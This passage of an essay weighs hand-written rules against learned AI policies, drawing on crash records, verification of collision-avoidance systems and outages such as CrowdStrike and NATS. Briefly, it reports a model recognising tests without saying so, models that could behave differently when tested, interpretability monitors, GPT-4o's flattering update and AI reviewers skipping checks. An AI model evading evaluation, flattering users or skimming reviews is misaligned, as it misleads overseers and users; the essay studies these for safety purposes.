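This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in the places where they operate. It isn't evidence about whether rules are safer than learning, because Waymo compares human drivers with a whole system that combines trained networks and hand-written code. Its cars also have detailed maps and sensors facing in every direction, and they never drive drunk or tired. Waymo breaks its results down by city and crash type, which doesn't show how much any component contributed. To measure the planner's contribution, the company would have to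 compare two versions of the system that differed only in the planner, as nuPlan does. The record does refute the claim that a car with learned components must be more dangerous than a human driver.

### Tesla's change of design

Tesla came closer to such an experiment when it replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a network. Tesla said in its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers in early 2024, that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets. Comparing crash rates before and after the change might show whether it made the cars safer.

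Public data don't appear to allow a safety comparison between hand-written and learned driving planners. That would require crash and mileage totals for each software version on similar roads. US regulators collect reports of crashes involving driver-assistance systems, but the reports don't include how far the cars have driven. Company-wide averages mix different roads, cars and software versions.

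Tesla's customers also had to supervise the system and take over when it made a mistake, so any crash rate would measure the software and the driver together. If the network drove more smoothly than the old code, drivers might have paid less attention, and crashes could have increased even if the software made fewer errors. It would be more informative to compare how often drivers had to prevent a collision before and after the change.

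## Can faults be found before a system is used?

Crash records like Waymo's accumulate only after people have been exposed to the risk. Before release, engineers can look for faults by reading the system, testing it or proving mathematically that it has certain properties. Hand-written rules are often easier to read and to prove things about, as people who trust them expect, but this depends more on the form of the system than on whether it was hand-written or learned. Even a readable system can keep its faults if nobody reads it before release.

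### A false rule about asthma

A hospital research project from the mid-1990s is a well-known argument for readable models. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe how its researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records a network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of a patient's characteristics. (The score is the chance that the model rates a patient who died as riskier than one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.)

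Another method in the project produced if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its output, which included this rule:

patient has asthma → lower risk of dying

The pattern was real because asthmatics who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent some of them home without that treatment.

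The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could correct this, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women may also have received prompt treatment, in which case a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients, even though it was less accurate. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one number.

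Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. The model adds up 56 terms, each of which a doctor can view as a graph. It scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so using a readable model sacrificed very little accuracy here. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect the same cause.

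Training produced the asthma rule, and people caught it because they could read it. The case is therefore evidence for readable models, not specifically for hand-written ones. Catching the rule also depended on what the readers already knew. Any doctor would question the idea that asthma protects people with pneumonia, but a false rule that sounded plausible might have gone unnoticed.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

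Reading through a model before release is a different task from checking its answers one at a time. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, on how well people check answers. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the formula, and others saw only its answers. The answers were the same in every version, so any difference in what people did came from the presentation.

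The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. That worked for ordinary apartments, but the researchers included one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced too high. People who could see the formula, including the amount it added per bathroom, corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

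People who saw the two-fact formula were much better at predicting its output, but understanding how it worked didn't help them catch the error.

This is probably because the formula gave people too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw any model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments essentially removed the disadvantage. It may also appear only when an apartment is obviously unusual. For an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the first two experiments found no significant difference in how far people departed from the formula's answer. The participants were members of the public, so trained operators might do better.

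The two studies are compatible. A specialist who checks a model term by term can find a bad rule, while someone who already has the system's answer may do worse when shown how the system reached it. A readable system is therefore worth reviewing before release, but its readability is a poor reason to rely on an operator to catch its mistakes, as Boeing and Uber did.

### Code that nobody reads

Faults in readable code can still go unnoticed if nobody reads it, as happened with Knight's abandoned trading feature, and AI now produces code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked in June 2025 for twice as many finished code changes per engineer. The company reached the target in its tenth month, when about 90% of changes were labelled as AI-written.

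Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also became more likely to approve changes without comment.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the number of follow-up fixes. This is evidence against a collapse in quality, but it covers only faults that somebody noticed soon. AI's share of the code rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026, so most of the AI-written changes had been in use for less than six months. That may be too short for some faults to appear, since the coding error at Knight did no harm for seven years.

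Reviewers check less when they trust the author more. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which a prompt told the reviewer how often the drafter made mistakes. When the prompt gave an error rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer looked something up in every review and no wrong figure reached the client. By the experiment's own time figures, misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of trouble later. The reviewer corrected the mistake in every review where it looked up a line exposing it, so the harm came entirely from not looking.

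### Reading a network

Anyone with access to a neural network can print out its weights, but reading them doesn't show what the network will do. Researchers have tried for years to break networks down into understandable components and describe how these work together, but a complete account has proved difficult to produce. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from this aim towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

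Translating a network's internal activity into text has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two language models together. One turns a snapshot of the network's activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about what the network was doing.

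Anthropic used the method when auditing its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a situation as a test, although its written answers didn't mention this. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods, because training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the numbers, whether or not they are true.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. The need for them is growing because a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it does. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

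This kind of description also covers less than a rule does, because it describes a network's activity at one moment in one case. The asthma rule applied to every asthmatic patient, so reading it once revealed a whole class of errors. A description of the network's activity can help people catch a fault as it happens or explain it afterwards, but it can't show that the network has no other faults.

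### How much testing is enough?

Testers don't need to understand a system's internals, so they can treat a hand-written strategy and a learned policy in the same way. Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of f failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

P = e^(−fT)

If the rate were high, a long run without failures would be unlikely. The usual 95% confidence limit is the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

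e^(−fT) = 0.05, so f = ln(20) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

If a system runs for 3,000 hours without failing, we can conclude only that it probably fails less than once per 1,000 hours. It may fail far less often, but the test can't show that.

A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per billion flight hours. The table shows how much failure-free testing it would take to demonstrate this rate and others.

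| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 1 per 28 million hours | 84 million | 9,600 years | 9.6 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The third row is roughly the rate at which the fault behind the Qantas 72 accident changed an aircraft's flight path. Airbus would have needed about 84 million hours of realistic test flying for a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once, so it isn't surprising that the tests missed the fault.

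If one failure occurs during the test, the hours needed to support the billion-hour target rise from 3 billion to about 4.7 billion. If engineers then fix the fault, they have a new system, and strictly speaking they must start counting test hours again from zero.

Simulation can produce flight hours much faster than test flights, but it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Simulated flights without frequent sensor spikes would never have exposed the A330's fault. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. If a language model can recognise a test and behaves differently in it, even a billion hours without a failure would be weak evidence that it is safe.

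The limit of 3 ÷ T applies when testing is the only evidence. Engineers who know how a system works can combine tests with other arguments, for example that a dangerous failure requires two independent units to fail together. If hand-written rules have an advantage against very rare failures, it has to come from such arguments, because testing can't provide it.

A company can use the same arithmetic to decide when it may stop reviewing a kind of work. *Counting the Bandages* recommends first completing about 3 ÷ q audits without finding a mistake, where q is the highest error rate the company would accept without review. If q is 1%, that is about 300 audits.

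### Checking every entry in the ACAS X table

A mathematical proof can cover every situation of a given kind, including those that nobody has thought to test. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the developers of ACAS X while the system was still changing. Its table was too large to verify directly, so they approached it in three steps:

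1. For each advisory, they worked out a "safe region", the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys the advisory can't have a near mid-air collision.
2. They proved that the safe regions were correct, using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion.
3. A computer then compared the table's advice with the safe regions at all 648.6 billion points on the table's grid.

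For an advisory to climb, the situation is safe if, at every future time t,

|r − zt| > 500 or h(t) < y(t) − 100

Here r is the horizontal distance in feet between two aircraft flying head-on, and z is their closing speed. The other aircraft's height at time t is h(t), and y(t) is the lowest height the pilot's own aircraft could have reached by then. In words, whenever the two are within 500 feet horizontally, the other aircraft must be more than 100 feet below. Because simple formulas define the region, checking one grid point takes only a little arithmetic.

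With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, 97.7% of the points passed, including points where no available advisory would have been safe. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice could lead to a near collision and another advisory would have been safer.

In one example, following the collision-avoidance table's advice could create a danger of collision. An aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away horizontally, is descending at the same rate, and the two will pass in about 22 seconds. If neither changes course, each will move about 1,100 feet vertically by then, leaving roughly 1,000 feet between them. But the table's advice to the climbing pilot was not to climb. A pilot who levels off at once gains only about another 155 feet, and the other aircraft then passes within 70 feet. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error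 mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, and the developers began to improve them.

Many of the 15 billion points are less alarming than this, because the analysis assumed that pilots follow an advisory forever, while ACAS X can change its advice a second later. A longer paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), extended the proof to advice that the system can still correct in time.

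The assumptions that the sensors are perfect and that the other aircraft never turns also leave out real dangers. The 2015 comparison covered only the grid points, although ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. It also ignored the adjustments that ACAS X makes to the table's scores, such as those near the ground. According to the 2016 paper, its assumptions "weaken the overall safety guarantees".

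The work proved where each advisory is safe under stated assumptions, but not that ACAS X is safe. It also gave the designers a precise list of places where the table's advice conflicted with those results. The computer could check all 648.6 billion entries, far more than a person could read, because the requirement was short and separate from the cost function that had produced the table. The safe regions don't depend on how a system chooses its advice, so engineers could also use them to check hand-written rules like those in TCAS.

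### Networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table was so large that researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. Other researchers then proved properties of individual outputs, for example that the networks advise a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such a proof doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other, since that depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft responds.

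Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the whole series by working backwards from collisions. They rounded all positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which left a finite number of inputs to try, and divided the possible collisions into 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept the positions from which the networks would have given the command that led there. They repeated this until no earlier positions were left, which meant the group was safe, or until the two aircraft were so far apart that the encounter hadn't begun.

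They also made the task as easy as possible for the networks, with perfect sensors, instant response to commands and another aircraft that always flew straight. The search still found collisions, usually within a minute, and replaying them on the original networks without rounding also ended in collisions. In one, a faster aircraft was approaching from behind, and the networks' aircraft was already moving out of its path when the networks turned it back in.

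In another case, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers. Bak and Tran think this jump is a strong candidate for the cause. If they are right, the fault lay partly in how people chose to represent the situation to the networks.

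Random testing would probably have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations, the number researchers originally used to evaluate the networks. When the aircraft began at different heights, there were 0.07 collisions per batch on average, so a batch had about a 93% chance of containing none. In 150 million such simulations, no collision involved an own-aircraft speed above 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

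One version of the system, which rounds its inputs to the grid, was proved to prevent all collisions under the ideal assumptions when the aircraft carrying it flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search found collisions again.

These networks were an early prototype, and the faults could have come from the compression or from the original table. Still, the results show that engineers can find and even rule out faults in a learned policy without understanding its weights. The method only requires running the network, so it works for a network of any size, as long as the network has few inputs. A black-and-white image of just 100 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, so nobody could check a camera-based driving network this way.

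### Proofs written by AI

The main obstacle to verifying ordinary software used to be labour, because a realistic program could take experts years. AI removed much of that labour in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

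A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers the behaviour of a complete Linux program from start to finish. AI models produced the proof with guidance from human experts. It applies to the machine code that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler, the program that translates a programmer's text into that code.

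AI's ability to prove facts about programs strengthens the case for explicit code, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Some requirements are the same for almost every program, such as never writing outside the memory it is allowed to use. People can state such a requirement once, and an AI can then prove that one program after another meets it. We can't state a comparable requirement for a network that drives a car, because "never hit a pedestrian" would first need a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

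Proofs that take little work to produce could also make up for some of the human review lost at the company that He and colleagues studied. A reviewer with twice as many changes to read will skim some of them, while a proof checker examines every step. But a person still has to make sure the statement being proved is the right one.

### What the proof is about

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for a verification company and welcome the new tools. In one of their examples, a developer at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe a software kit in formal logic and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. But finding bugs doesn't show that code is correct, and they argue that the hard part is now deciding what to prove. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*,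 is also optimistic about the field but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

Some hand-written systems that did serious harm, such as the selling program in the flash crash and Robodebt's income averaging, would have passed a proof of correctness because they worked as specified. A proof that MCAS followed its trimming rule would also have succeeded, but an attempt to prove that it met Boeing's own design requirements should have failed and exposed the problem. At Knight, it would have been impossible to prove that the router never traded more shares than a customer had ordered.

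Testing removes many coding errors but leaves mistaken requirements in place. The systems in which accidents happen have already been through some testing, so these cases don't show that most software faults are faults of specification. As proofs become easier to produce, they should remove more coding errors, and a larger share of the remaining accidents will then come from mistaken requirements.

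Learned policies have the same weakness. The pneumonia models did what they were trained to do, which was to predict who had died in the hospital's records, but the hospital needed to know who would die without treatment. No proof that a model fitted the records well could have revealed this difference, though a doctor could have noticed it by reading the asthma rule.

### What regulators accept

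Aviation authorities have long accepted software based on how engineers developed and tested it, because flight hours alone can't demonstrate the required reliability. The usual standard, DO-178C, suits hand-written code. It requires developers to link each requirement to the code that implements it and to measure how much of the code's structure their tests exercise.

This second measure means much less for a table or a network. Jeannin and colleagues call tests that aim to cover every path through a program "hopelessly insufficient" for ACAS X, because most of its important decisions come from the numbers in the table. The code that looks up an entry is short, so a few tests could run every line while trying almost none of the 648.6 billion points. Likewise, a single input can run nearly all of a network's code. Bak and Tran suggest that rounding a network's inputs could help with certification,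 because the network then behaves like a very large table that a computer can check exhaustively. Rounding usually reduces performance slightly.

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems whose rules were defined only by people, but who defined the rules is a poor guide to whether anyone can find the faults. The Act would probably cover a trained model with 56 graphs that a doctor can inspect and correct, but not a benefits formula like Robodebt's.

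## How far does a failure spread, and how quickly can it be stopped and repaired?

No amount of reading, testing or proof will catch every fault. The harm from the faults that remain depends on how many copies of a system fail together and how long they stay broken. The formula for expected harm dealt with one system at a time. When a fault affects many copies, the harm from a single failure is

k × (c + d × (n + m))

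Here k is the number of copies that fail. As before, c is the immediate harm and d is the harm per minute, but both are now per copy. It takes n minutes to notice the failure and another m minutes to stop it. If c is small, severity is roughly the harm per minute from each copy, times the total number of minutes, times the number of copies.

Suppose a faulty update costs £1 a minute on each of a million machines and runs for an hour, for a total of £60 million. Halving the response time would save £30 million. Sending the update to 1% of the machines first, and noticing the fault there within the hour, would save £59.4 million.

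The number of copies depends mostly on how many customers use the system and whether they all get an update at once. The harm per minute depends on the system's job and any limits around it. Knight lost about $10 million a minute because nothing capped its orders, not because people had written its rules. Whether the rules were written by hand or learned matters mainly because it affects how easily people can recognise a fault and find its cause. But a company can often go back to the previous version without knowing what went wrong.

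### A system that stopped itself

A fail-stop system halts when it detects an error instead of continuing to produce doubtful output. Halting limits the harm from wrong output, but the loss of the system can also cause harm.

On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for UK airspace halted within about 20 seconds of receiving one unusual plan, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The software works out where each aircraft will enter and leave UK airspace so that controllers can see that part of its route. The unusual plan was valid and was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. A European system had added extra waypoints (named points along the route) before passing the plan on.

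The software found the entry point, then looked for an exit point that was also in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates because only the European system had listed them. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it, treated this as corrupt data, and disconnected itself. The backup took over, ran the same code on the same plan, and disconnected itself too.

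Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 in a normal busy hour. Controllers never received the false route, and the reviewers knew of no safety incident that resulted directly from the failure. But NATS, the company that runs the service, had to restrict flights. About 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled, about 95,000 others were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The reviewers put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Automatic processing was down for just under six hours, so each minute of the outage cost between £210,000 and £280,000 on average.

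Engineers spent much of that time finding the cause. Whenever they reconnected the software, a message queue sent it the same plan and it halted again. The engineer who could do a full restart was at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS called the software's supplier only after four hours, and the supplier estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. Processing resumed 1 hour 48 minutes after the call. NATS estimates that manual entry can keep up for about two hours before flights need restricting, so an immediate call might have avoided most of the disruption. But the supplier might have taken longer if called at the start, because NATS' engineers would not yet have ruled out the possibilities they had eliminated by the time they called.

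The reviewers concluded that the software should have set the one bad plan aside and carried on. NATS replied that the software couldn't determine whether the problem affected one plan or many, and that halting was the safest choice because it raised an alarm at once. The supplier added that later messages amend earlier ones, so losing a plan could corrupt what followed. The reviewers weren't persuaded. A rule that passed the first bad plan to a person, and halted the software only if several more followed, might have addressed part of NATS' concern.

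The backup did not help because NATS had installed it mainly to cover hardware failures. The company uses different software for the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but considers this expensive. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Addendum* (2026) confirms that the organisations concerned have either completed each of the review's 34 recommendations or made it part of their regular practice.

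Whether halting is the right response depends on the task. Knight could have stopped trading at little cost, but a driverless car on a motorway can't just switch off. A learned policy can have a fail-stop check too, if people can state what counts as an impossible output. For example, it is easy to state that an aircraft can't leave before it arrives, however the software found its answer.

### One update, 8.5 million computers

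CrowdStrike sells software that protects computers against attackers. On 19 July 2024, it sent customers new rules for detecting suspicious behaviour, and one of them crashed every Windows computer that tried to apply it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the rules as "behavioral heuristics", separate from the AI models in the same product.

The definition of this type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. This fault had been in the product since February but did no harm at first, because every earlier rule accepted any value for the last input and the software never had to look it up. One of the July rules required a particular value for that input. When the software tried to read the missing 21st input, it read memory it wasn't meant to access and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's own checking program had approved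 the rule because the program was also written for 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had by then affected 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 machines a minute. Many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* detected disruptions at 759 American hospitals.

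Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but some that had received it crashed again before they could download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers separate repair steps for these computers. It took almost eleven days for about 99% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software to come back online.

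A staged release would have greatly reduced k. If CrowdStrike had sent the rules to 1% of these machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. It already released new versions of the program, which contained the learned models, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent the hand-written rules to all customers at once, whichever version they had chosen, because it wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. In this product, then, the learned models were deployed more cautiously than the rules. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for the rules too.

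### When fixing the fault doesn't end the outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies, and many of its own services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Computers find the database through DNS, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. On the night of 19 October 2025, all the addresses for DynamoDB in one region disappeared from DNS.

Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* traces this to a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. One program drew up lists of addresses, and three copies of another program put them into effect. Each copy checked that its list was newer than the current one, but only once, before starting work. The failure then took three steps:

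1. One copy ran unusually slowly, so its check was out of date by the time it replaced a newer list with its old one.
2. A second copy, which was clearing away old lists, deleted the one that had just come into use.
3. The deletion left the records in an inconsistent state that none of the three copies could repair.

AWS ran three copies so that the service could keep working if one failed, but this fault could happen only because there was more than one copy.

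Engineers identified the source within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours 37 minutes. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, so the original fault accounts for only 18% of it. During the fault, a system that manages AWS's servers lost its connections to many of them. When the database returned, the management system tried to restore so many connections at once that attempts expired before finishing, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had no set procedure for this, and eventually resolved it by limiting new work and restarting selected machines. The resulting backlog then caused automatic health checks to remove working equipment.

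The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that users sent the tracking site DownDetector over 11 million reports of problems at more than 2,500 companies during the AWS outage. AWS switched off the responsible automation worldwide until it could correct the fault. A learned program that deleted the same addresses would have set off much the same sequence, because other services' dependence on the database prolonged the outage.

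### Withdrawing a learned model

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a learned system that was then a main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made it excessively flattering. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and it says this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

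The withdrawal was therefore complete about five days after the release began, and OpenAI spent the first three recognising the problem. A crashed computer is obvious at once, but this fault could make the update appear successful. The small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the other results. A small trial would have exposed CrowdStrike's fault in minutes, but it didn't expose this one because OpenAI was measuring users' approval, which flattery can raise.

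OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. So the engineers had a short list of recent changes to suspect, but no single faulty line to correct.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

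The CrowdStrike fault affected only computers that ran CrowdStrike's software. If learned models from different companies make the same mistakes, a failure can spread beyond one company's customers, and using one model to check another will catch fewer of them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

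How much this weakens a second opinion depends on both models' error rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the probability that both accept a false statement:

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each model accepts a false statement, and r is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false statements and their errors are independent, both will accept the same 4% of false statements. This share rises to 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36 and to 8.2% with 0.26.

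Those two correlations are close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured when they read 15 models' judgements from their internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method of reading the same activity, it was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a second model's accuracy matters more than who made it.

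Shared errors also vary by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models tested failed on the same 5.2% of problems in one mathematics test, so combining their answers could not have helped on those problems. On each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right.

When many employers use the same hiring program, critics fear that the people it rejects will be turned away everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If all 20 used the same ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview. With rankings from randomly chosen language models, the figure was about 20%, and with independent random rankings it would be 0.3%. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, nevertheless doubt that a single algorithm raises the risk of this kind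 of exclusion, and find the other objections to relying on one inconclusive. Their argument concerns decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so it offers little reassurance about a fault that makes thousands of systems fail on the same day.

Hand-written systems can share mistakes too. The designers of ACAS X kept the altitude limits of TCAS, so neither system would have told the jet's crew to manoeuvre before the Washington collision. Language models could make shared mistakes more common in ordinary code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI coding assistants appear to be standardising how programmers write and implement code, though not their overall approach to a problem. If thousands of companies accept the same reasonable-looking suggestion, they may all acquire the same weakness without sharing any software.

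### Going back, rewriting and retraining

The quickest remedy is often to restore the previous version. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 descended for several seconds without a command from its pilots before the autopilot corrected it (Scramble, *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*). On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need, and the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) issued an emergency order the same day. EASA (2026) attributes the weakness to a software update in one of the aircraft's computers.

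Airlines operating about 6,000 aircraft spent that weekend making the change, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). EASA's directive now in force lists version L104 as affected and L103+ as safe, so the remedy was mostly to go back one version. The directive also covers some computers that can't load new software, which airlines presumably had to replace.

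Going back doesn't require anyone to understand the fault, so it works for weights as well as for code. The times in these five cases don't favour either kind of system:

| Failure | Strategy | Time until the fault stopped or people withdrew it | Time until normal service |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK air traffic | Hand-written | 20 seconds (it halted itself) | 9.5 hours |
| CrowdStrike | Hand-written | 78 minutes | Almost 11 days |
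| AWS | Hand-written | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14.5 hours |
| GPT-4o | Learned | About 5 days | About 5 days |
| Airbus A320 | Hand-written | 29 days from the incident to the order | Much of the work done in the following weekend |

GPT-4o took longer to withdraw than the three systems that caused outages, but flattery is much harder to notice than an outage. The A320 fault, which was in hand-written code, took even longer to trace because it had appeared for only a few seconds.

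Written rules should have a clearer advantage when people want to correct the fault and keep the new version. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote a check for mismatched inputs on the day of the crash, and it went into use eight days later. A second correction, which stops the software reading beyond the end of its list, was ready after six days, but CrowdStrike expected to need three weeks to release it for all the affected versions. Finding and changing the faulty line was faster than releasing the correction. This gap is wider in aviation, where a few changes to TCAS's rules took nearly six years.

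OpenAI could not make such a correction to GPT-4o's weights. It quickly wrote a new system prompt, but this only reduced the problem. The lasting fix is to retrain the model, which can change every weight, so developers have to test everything again, including behaviour that was fine before. With code, an engineer can see which lines have changed and focus testing on those and whatever depends on them. GPT-4o shows that further training can add a serious fault to a working model, though we can't tell from one release how often this happens.

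Rewriting code can also add faults or remove protections. In June 2024, NATS discovered that the original 2018 version of its flight-plan software would have coped with the Los Angeles flight, because it contained a check that would have passed the plan to a person and let the software process the rest. The supplier left the check out when it rewrote much of the software in 2021, and NATS hadn't known that the check existed.

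*Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, cites a FlightGlobal report that the A320 update was designed to protect against loss of control in flight. Radiation can flip a stored bit at random, and one contributor suggests that the new code might contain a condition that such a flip upsets more easily than anything in the old code. If FlightGlobal is right, airlines that went back to the earlier version also gave up the protection that the new one was meant to add.

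## Do hand-written limits around a learned policy give the best of both?

Restoring an earlier version of a policy takes hours or days, but a limit that runs alongside the policy can act within a fraction of a second. Such limits work well when engineers can define the danger using what the system measures, and when a simple action can still avert it. One such limit on F-16 fighter jets has saved at least a dozen pilots. Limits help much less when the danger has no clear boundary or the information about it is false.

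### The Simplex design

A safety filter is a separate component that overrides or corrects another controller's action when that action would break a stated limit. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, start from a widely used filter called Simplex, which one of them, Lui Sha, described in 2001. It has three parts:

1. A high-performance controller, which can be a trained network, proposes each action.
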